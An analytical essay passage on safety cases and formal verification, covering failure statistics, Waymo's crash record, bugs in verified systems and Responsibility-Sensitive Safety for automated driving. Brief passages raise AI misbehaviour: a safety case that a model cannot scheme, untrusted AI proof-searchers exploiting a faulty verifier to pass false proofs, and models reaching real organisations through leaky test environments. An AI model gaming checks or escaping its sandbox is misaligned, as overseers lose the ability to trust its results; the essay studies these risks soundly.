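With no other evidence, a year without failure gives an even chance of another clean year and only a one-in-11 chance of ten more. To be confident of a billion clean hours after seeing a thousand, an observer must have been nearly convinced before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for such confidence, including good development practice, fault tolerance and formal proof, and concluded that none could support claims of such extreme reliability.

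A proof can still take the in-model term of the two-term bound far below what testing could show. The model-failure term usually depends on field experience. If the model never failed in n trials, engineers can justify a figure no lower than about 3/n for that term unless they know something more, such as the physics of a brake.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three covers failures that somebody has already defined. Another piece of statistics deals with event types that have never occurred in the records at all. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). In the form that *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives,

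$$P(\text{the next event is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

It may seem odd that a count of things that did happen can measure things that didn't. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, sets out the identity behind it. Let type y have probability p_y. The chance that n observations all miss y and the next one is y is p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ. Adding this up over all types gives the expected probability of something new. Now take n + 1 observations and ask how many types occur exactly once. A type can do so in n + 1 ways, since its single appearance may come first, second or last, and each way has probability p_y(1 − p_y)ⁿ. Hence

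$$\frac{E[N_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n,$$

which is the same sum. With a large sample it hardly matters whether we divide by n or n + 1.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events on the road and sorted them by type, and 40 types occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 40/10,000, or one in 250. If a car meets something unusual every 500 miles, it would meet a new type about every 125,000 miles, and a fleet driving a million miles a week would meet about eight new types a week. This calculation estimates how much remains unknown, which the sorting of scenarios in ISO 21448 cannot do on its own, and it does not require anyone to have been hurt.

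*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that a learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. The paper proposes using the result to guide how much data each situation needs and when the system should decline to act.

The estimate measures only how often new types of event occur. The next new type might be a paddling pool on the motorway or a bridge that has just collapsed. If one new type in a thousand leads to harm, the risk in the example is four per million unusual events, and if one in ten does, it is 400 per million. The data would show the same 40 types seen once in both cases. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that existing results cover the total probability of everything unseen and do not divide it among the possibilities. Extremely rare events contribute almost nothing to that total, so a fleet's estimate could fall by nine tenths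 after it has met most of the ordinary oddities, even if it is no better prepared for the collapsed bridge.

The estimate also depends on how the engineers classify events. If they count a fallen sofa and a fallen mattress as separate types instead of grouping both as fallen furniture, more types occur only once and the estimate rises.

The last difficulty is that the estimate assumes a stable world and independent observations. *Forking* tested it under fairly favourable conditions, using training text to estimate how often a familiar string would continue in a way not seen in that text, then comparing the result with held-out text. For strings that had occurred between one and 1,000 times, the estimate was between 86% and 94% of the true rate. The shortfall may arise because text comes in documents with their own topics, so the observations are not independent. Conditions on a road can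 change far more. If a company puts thousands of electric scooters on the pavements in June, an estimate based on the previous winter will be too low, and there will be no sign of this in the winter's data.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its crash record together with an estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts every crash in which one of its cars was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault, and reports these differences:

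| Crashes involving | Compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% lower | 841 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 82% lower | 357 |
| An injured pedestrian | 93% lower | 87 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where average drivers would have had 58. Luck cannot explain such a gap. A fleet with a true crash rate about 85% below the human rate would average 8.8 serious crashes over that distance, and would have three or fewer only about one time in 40. So the reduction is probably at least 85%, if the human benchmark is right.

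The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas, weighted toward the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo corrects for underreporting of crashes with any injury, but not of crashes with serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles. It was peer-reviewed in 2025, but it is also Waymo's own work.

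An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but that in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

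Critics in the same article object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of good sensors and automatic braking. Waymo's partial answer is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's injury rate may also look low because some of its cars are empty and have no passenger to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. But airbags in a Waymo car go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen as steeply as injury crashes. Overall, there is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same city streets.

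The evidence on deaths is weaker. The 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they were not free of fatalities. *Data*, an article from a Tucson news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If that were the only fatality in the record, the 95% upper limit on the fatality rate would be about 4.74 divided by the distance, because a fleet with an expected 4.74 fatalities has a 5% chance of having at most one. That is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet with exactly that human rate would average about three deaths over this distance and would have at most one about a fifth of the time. The human rate is also a national average, which is not quite the right comparison for city streets. Waymo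 says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and does not report them separately.

The comparison also leaves out freeways and covers only cities with little or no snow. It pools many versions of the software, so it describes average performance over all the miles better than the performance of the current version. It also cannot establish how likely it is that many cars will fail at once, such as when a faulty update affects thousands on the same afternoon, because miles driven by cars with the same software are not independent trials of that event.

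Crash statistics miss some dangerous behaviour. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars near school buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had come after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. These violations occurred in a known scenario, a school bus with flashing lights. In safety-case terms, each was a rebutting defeater for the claim that the car obeys school-bus signals, and the later ones also rebutted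 the claim that Waymo had fixed the problem. Both failures were compatible with an injury rate 82% below that of human drivers.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that overall dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide before each release whether its cars are safe enough, and later uses its crash record to check whether that safety case was sound. It does not offer the crash record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

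### When a persuasive case is wrong

People write safety cases for systems they want to put into service, so they tend to look for evidence that those systems are safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. It also found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the search for defeaters as a formality.

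Developers of advanced AI systems have begun to write safety cases too, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them "nascent". Google DeepMind wrote one to argue that an AI model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers needed a clearer account of what the case covered, such as whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", but it did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight. Without these details, a reviewer cannot tell whether the evidence applies to the system that will be deployed.

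Supporters of safety cases reply that a valid proof with a false premise is just as persuasive as a flawed safety case, and just as wrong. For them, it matters more whether a critic can find the weak premise. Bloomfield and Rushby would make weak premises easier to find by recording every defeater and the response to it. They also suggest that a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but note that these reviewers usually arrive after most of the case is written.

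The stronger reply is that developers can correct a safety case when events reveal gaps in it. The DeepMind reviewers found gaps in a written case, and the school-bus violations exposed one in Waymo's driving, although a year after the first federal inquiry the regulator was still asking whether Waymo had fixed it. Such correction works best when failures are fairly frequent and mostly survivable. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes, and its engineers can study each one.

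Operating experience cannot correct a safety case in time to prevent a failure that can happen only once. The case has to be right beforehand, and given Littlewood and Strigini's result, testing is unlikely to ensure that it is. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs most of all for systems that could fail this way, but the world model behind such a proof would also have no record of that failure to correct it.

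## Where formally verified systems have failed

Supporters and sceptics both accept that a proof depends on its premises, but disagree about how often those premises fail. Some evidence comes from systems that engineers verified and others then tried to break, including data servers, a compiler, the protocol behind much of the world's Wi-Fi traffic, an operating system kernel and a small drone.

### Three verified distributed systems

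In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several servers that hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes. A computer had checked a proof that each system's code implements its protocol correctly.

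The researchers read the code and specifications, listed each system's assumptions, and tested whether they held. One of their tools simulated problems that real networks and disks may cause, such as delivering a packet twice or writing only half a file before a crash. They also checked whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, appeared in the others. They searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol errors.

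They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the proven code and the network, disk or memory | 11 | A server applied an update twice when the network duplicated a packet |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. The duplicated update occurred in Chapar, whose algorithms assume a reliable network but whose code sent updates over UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. As a result, a user could see a reply to a message and then find an older version of the message. Chapar's developers answered that the data stay consistent if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They are right, but the guarantee depends on that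 assumption, as the guarantee in the braking example depends on a dry road.

Another bug in that row involved code generated from a proven program. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server tried to list all the missed requests, ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover memory limits.

IronFleet's servers carry out each request only once, even if it arrives twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they read the property they had promised more narrowly, but a user who expected the proof to cover duplicate requests would have been relying on an unproved property.

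The build tool's failure is more worrying, because the tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start, and the build tool stopped reading the output before it reached the crash message. Fonseca and colleagues point out that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. This applies to the plan to let untrusted AI systems search for proofs, because a system searching for anything that passes could find such a fault and exploit it. The plan therefore needs the software around the proof checker to be as trustworthy as the checker.

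For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined one year of bug reports, 555 in all, from four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This suggests that proof prevents protocol errors, but those made up only about 2% of the total. About 70% of the bugs were in storage and management tools, and the verified prototypes lacked many of the features that make those parts complicated. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing bug counts between small prototypes and large products with many users.

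In a mailing-list post about the study's findings, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asks which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, and the study's findings cannot resolve it.

A proof about a protocol's design also does not cover code that somebody later writes from that design. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* (2026), a blog post from a software testing company, discusses bugs in unverified programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Antithesis thinks there would be many orders of magnitude more bugs without Raft's formal specification, but that the finished code is only as solid as the assumptions of the people or language models that wrote it.

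### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with a tool that generates random programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without warning.

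CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof for most of its translation. Researchers found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. In one case, a program compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled code treated −1 as the larger. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

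"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports an error in the PowerPC processor model used by CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the model left out this limit. CompCert therefore produced instructions with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which runs after CompCert, would catch such values, and it did.

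A compiler's middle stages rearrange code to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages of every other compiler they tested, but they found none in CompCert's, even after about six years of processor time. This is better evidence for the value of proof than the comparison of distributed systems, because the same tool tested all the compilers.

Later tests found faults in newer versions of CompCert. In a comment on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, someone who worked on CompCert describes missing cases that made its back end stop with an internal error, which is a nuisance but does not produce a wrong program.

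### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the security protocol most Wi-Fi networks used in 2017, has two main parts. In the handshake, a device and a router agree on a fresh secret key. The encryption protocol then combines this key with a counter that goes up with every message, so that it never encrypts two messages the same way.

A 2005 proof established that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters or replays messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as the counter never repeats under the same key. Vanhoef notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) that password guessing was the only attack anyone had found in over a decade.

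In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within range of a Wi-Fi network could read traffic protected by WPA2, despite its security proofs. Radio links lose messages, so a router that gets no answer resends part of the handshake. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which reset the encryption's packet counter to zero. They then encrypted new packets with keystream they had already used, so the encryption's security proof no longer applied.

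The theorem about the handshake is still true, because the attack does not reveal the key. Its model left out the step in which a device installs the key, so the proof could not cover what happens when a device installs the key twice. Matthew Green writes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, but apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together. He attributes this to the number of cases, which grows exponentially as parts are added.

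The repair also took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure with only an informal argument that it would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks. It covers the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter, which earlier models of this type had ruled out by assuming perfect encryption. The researchers proved that the keys stay secret in this model once certain later countermeasures are added.

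A formal model missed the flaw, and a wider model succeeded where informal reasoning about the repair had failed. But someone had to discover the behaviour before anyone could add it to the model. The new proof also covers only the protocol's design, not devices that implement it incorrectly.

### Why proven parts do not add up

Three components with 1,000 possible states each can have up to a billion (1,000³) combined states, so engineers often prove properties of one component at a time, using assume-guarantee reasoning. Under its contract, each component keeps its guarantee if its neighbours and surroundings meet its assumption. To combine the components, the engineer shows that the guarantees of some imply the assumptions of others.

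Take the car from the braking example, travelling at 20 m/s with a 54 m gap, and divide it into three components:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Visibility is at least 100 m (V) | The reported distance never exceeds the true one (D) |
| Brakes | The road has enough grip (G) | Deceleration is at least 6 m/s² within 1 s of a command (B) |
| Controller | D and B | The car never hits a stationary obstacle (S) |

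In symbols, the three proofs combine as follows:

$$V \to D, \qquad G \to B, \qquad (D \text{ and } B) \to S, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad (V \text{ and } G) \to S.$$

The assumptions about neighbours have disappeared because the neighbours guarantee them. V and G remain because no component controls fog or ice. However many components an engineer adds, some assumptions about the environment will remain, and somebody has to check them by other means. Such assumptions can also fail in systems without a formal proof. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments, which were supposed to be closed, had let its models reach real organisations.

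The connection between verified components can also fail on a clear, dry day. Suppose the sensor's makers measure distance from the windscreen and the controller's makers measure it from the front bumper, 2 m further forward. Each team's proof is valid under its own definition of distance. But when the sensor reports 54 m, the bumper is only 52 m from the obstacle. The car needs just over 53 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The Wi-Fi flaw was the same type of failure. The encryption proof assumed that the counter would never repeat, but nobody had shown that the handshake guaranteed this.

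Components can also affect one another in ways that no contract covers. If the sensor and the brakes share a battery, hard braking might lower the voltage enough to restart the sensor. None of the three contracts includes voltage, so an engineer could check every join and still miss the problem.

Proofs about individual components can also fail to make the whole system safe when each proof assumes that the other components behave correctly. For example, two robots in a corridor might each have a proof that it stays in its own half if the other does. If both cross the line at the same moment, both proofs remain valid because each one's assumption was false. The usual remedy is to prove that each robot stays in its half at any given step if the other has done so at all earlier steps. If both start in their own halves, neither can then be the first to cross.

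### seL4's list of assumptions

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish the premises of their proofs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, on one family of processors.
- Some 1,200 lines of boot code have started the kernel properly.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
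- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.

The proof that secrets do not leak rests on another false premise, as the developers acknowledge. It assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can flow, but the model leaves out timing, so information might still leak through how long an operation takes.

The developers do not see these assumptions as a weakness, because a short list lets users check a few specific things instead of thousands of lines of code. They also think the assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof. They have since shortened the list. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct, but an automatic tool now checks the compiled code for some processors.

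seL4 says that its proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. But not every property holds on every platform, and users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has yet proved.

### The HACMS drone

The American defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against real attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. A "red team" of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles, with full access to the source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

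Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it has no memory errors of the kind hackers often exploit, and that it drops any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthenticated sender. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter, though an enemy can still stop messages from arriving by jamming the radio. One of their tools used assume-guarantee contracts to check properties of the whole system.

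After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks with the source code and documents, and could not break in. DARPA later moved to a much larger helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. After the programme ended, the agency invited anyone at a hacking convention to try to take over a system with HACMS software. The programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that nobody succeeded.

This is a real success, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to proof. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so checking who sent each command might alone have stopped the first takeover. The new version also had slightly fewer functions at that stage, and the rules excluded physical access and attacks on hardware. The rule of three does not apply because attackers' attempts are not random trials. Six weeks without a break-in therefore do not give a probability that a better-funded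 team would fail in a year.

Adoption has been slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports plans for trials on another drone 13 years after HACMS began. It also quotes a claim that formal methods "practically eliminate the debugging piece" of software development, but the bugs found in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar show that this isn't true of whole systems.

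### How far the evidence goes

All of these failures came from a false premise, an incomplete specification or an unproved part. This was partly inevitable, because a system with a valid proof can violate its specification only if a premise is false. But nobody could have known beforehand that long, well-informed searches would find almost no faults of the types the proofs addressed. I would not put much weight on any one search, but together they give good reason to think that proof removes the faults it targets.

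The premises that failed were mostly about ordinary events. Networks duplicate packets, memory runs out, disks stop halfway through a write and routers repeat messages. Engineers knew about all these behaviours, but the designers had left them out of their assumptions. In the distributed systems, the faults lay mainly in a few hundred lines of code around the proven part, and Fonseca and colleagues built tests that automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults. Testing that surrounding code therefore takes little effort and complements proof effectively.

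These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because documented failures are a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to write a paper about a bug in verified software than about a verified system that has run for ten years without trouble. Other failures may have gone unnoticed, and researchers find bugs only in the parts they examine. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, excluded the core of the verifier, the operating system and the hardware from their study. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, write that there is still considerable disagreement even about whether building verified software is practical.

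The sample also comes from environments that suit proof unusually well, because people designed the networks, disks and processors and documented much of how they behave. That helps to explain ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, but it makes the omissions more troubling for open environments. If experts overlooked a duplicated packet, which UDP allows, they will probably overlook more on a road, where no comparable specification exists. Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance, for instance, must also assume how pilots will act.

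## Whether cautious assumptions can cover events nobody modelled

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people as a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and engineers do the same for vehicles. The model is sound if the set contains every behaviour that can really occur. Verification researchers call such a set an over-approximation, because it usually also includes many behaviours that never happen. The proof often has to cover only the worst behaviour in the set. For example, a car that can stop behind a lorry braking at 8 m/s² can usually stop behind one that brakes more gently.

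A system that relies on cautious assumptions must always be ready for the worst event in the set it treats as possible. Researchers disagree about whether that set can be wide enough to include events nobody modelled and still leave the system free to do something useful. Two collision-avoidance systems, one for cars and one for aircraft, show how much this method can achieve.

### A following distance for any driver ahead

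Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. For two cars in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right),$$

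where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time,
- b_min is the least it will then brake, and
- b_max is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before its brakes act, if it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

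Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car. Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ m}.$$

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make the "proper response" defined in RSS. Within the response time, it must start braking at b_min or harder and continue until the gap is safe again. The proof takes these episodes in turn. The cars are not touching while the gap is safe, and when it becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to stop. Each episode therefore ends with either a safe gap or the rear car stationary.

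The proof doesn't require a model of the driver in front, who may brake, coast or speed up at will. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this as treating each vehicle as a black box and imposing a contract on it. Here, the contract is that the front car doesn't reverse and never brakes harder than b_max.

An engineer who distrusts that limit can raise it. If the car in front may stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 68 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane at that speed then carries about 980 cars an hour instead of 1,500. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with this setting treats every car ahead as stationary, and say traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the limits.

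### Blame as part of the rule

Keeping a safe gap in front does not stop other drivers from hitting the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car closely surrounded by others on a motorway, which cannot rule out a collision whatever it does. A car could be sure of avoiding that position only by staying parked. They therefore exclude from the set of events considered whatever a careful driver may reasonably assume will not happen. They base what counts as reasonable on the duty of care in tort law, which they turn into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

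Under the same rules, a road user who fails to make the proper response in a dangerous situation is responsible for the accident that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody collides if everybody obeys the rules, which they call "utopia". If only one car obeys them, it may still be in a collision, but the aim is that it will not have caused the collision.

This is no longer an over-approximation in the strict sense, because real drivers do things that the set leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their model sound, by which they mean that it agrees with how people interpret the law. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explicitly excludes the case where a comet hits the car in front and stops it instantly, treating this as an act of God for which nobody would hold the car behind responsible.

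Some of the excluded collisions are much more ordinary. In one, a car is following another along a motorway at 30 m/s when the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the follower could not see until then. Even if the follower reacts instantly and brakes at 10 m/s², it needs 45 m to stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that people commonly drive closer than that. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. When that assumption is false, the follower must brake or swerve if it can, but it may hit the stationary vehicle without being to blame. It is unclear whether anyone is to blame in that case, because the car that swerved is not part of the collision.

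RSS treats pedestrians similarly. On a residential street they have priority, and RSS allows for a standing person who starts to walk at any moment. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person covers 50 cm, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. But at a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it can pass at normal speed. The earlier model, in which a pedestrian at the kerb might step out at any time, held the car to 23 km/h. RSS permits the higher speed by excluding that step from the behaviours the car must allow for. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, it could hit her without having broken a rule.

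Mobileye defends this kind of choice with the example of a residential road lined with parked cars. The safest car would creep along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, but it would block traffic, so society accepts a "reasonable risk" instead.

*proveably safe self driving cars* (Manheim, 2024) uses RSS as evidence that proofs can work in the physical world. The essay originally claimed that cars obeying the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Commenters objected that roads can be slippery and that pedestrians don't follow RSS. Manheim then revised the claim to say that such cars would "cause" accidents, rather than "have" them, only if their sensors were wrong. He also added exceptions for meteors and pedestrians who jump out, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title, meaning that the proof holds only if its assumptions do. He argues that a safe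 driver is one who doesn't cause harm, and that an AI system required to prevent all harm would need the power of a universal dictator.

That is a sensible standard for courts and insurers, but it is narrower than whole-system safety, because a collision hurts people whoever caused it. In the two-term bound, the collisions that RSS excuses belong to the model-failure term, and proving the car blameless does not reduce them. RSS can also assign blame wrongly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS judges a car unfavourably for departing from the proper response, even if this turns out to help other road users.

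### From 1.4 to 727 metres

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined how the following-distance rule performs on real roads. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed one of the three, which if anything makes their criticism more credible.

The RSS formula for following distance can miss a collision because it compares only the places where the two vehicles come to rest. For example, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². If the car takes 0.5 s to respond and does not accelerate during that time, the formula gives a safe gap of about 21 m. But the car gains 23.5 m on the lorry before their speeds are equal, so with a gap of 22 m it hits the lorry, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's. The original theorem is still true, because its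 proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one can. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover cases where the rear vehicle can brake harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* later gave a machine-checked proof that RSS is safe and optimal in the direction of travel.

The larger problem is the range of conditions. Koopman and colleagues computed the gap for two cars at 25 m/s with different braking abilities, given here as fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²):

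| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | Up to 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 1 g or more | 727 m |

A single rule covering all of these would keep cars 727 m apart even on a dry summer afternoon. That distance might still be too short in their example of an icy valley, where the car in front slides down one side and up the other, then slides back into the car behind.

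They propose dividing driving into many small sets of conditions, such as "dry, flat, 54–56 mph" or "possible ice on a bridge". Engineers prove a safe gap for each set, and the car estimates which set it is in. They admit that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about proofs in general. But it cleanly separates the proof inside each set from the probability that the car has picked the right set. Engineers can then work on that probability directly, for example by having the car test its brakes occasionally. The proof still doesn't cover cases where the car picks the wrong set, or where the road changes from one set to another during an emergency stop.

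More recent work tries to adapt the limits to conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites earlier calibration studies indicating that limits matched to average human driving may be too lax in bad conditions and too strict in good ones. It proposes adjusting them to the scene with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting system, infers the limits from how the surrounding vehicles have moved. Either method can remove needless caution, but the limits no longer represent the worst case, because a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes may still be able to brake at 8 m/s².

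Standards bodies have the same difficulty. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions that a car's safety model must make about other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) took numerical limits for the standard from recorded traffic, choosing values with a measurable rate of occurrence, so some real behaviour is bound to fall outside the limits. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other.

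RSS is used despite these limitations. Mobileye says its driving policy is based on the rules (*responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road*), and its *AV Safety* page reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD approved the company's safety approach for cars that drive without a human on standby in May 2026. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, starts from the RSS distances but replaces them with a version closer to the physical limit, because the originals are deliberately conservative. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS as a second check on who was responsible for a simulated crash, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. These uses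 show that engineers find the rules useful, but they don't show how often other road users break the assumptions, a figure that a whole-system guarantee would need.

### Advice to pilots

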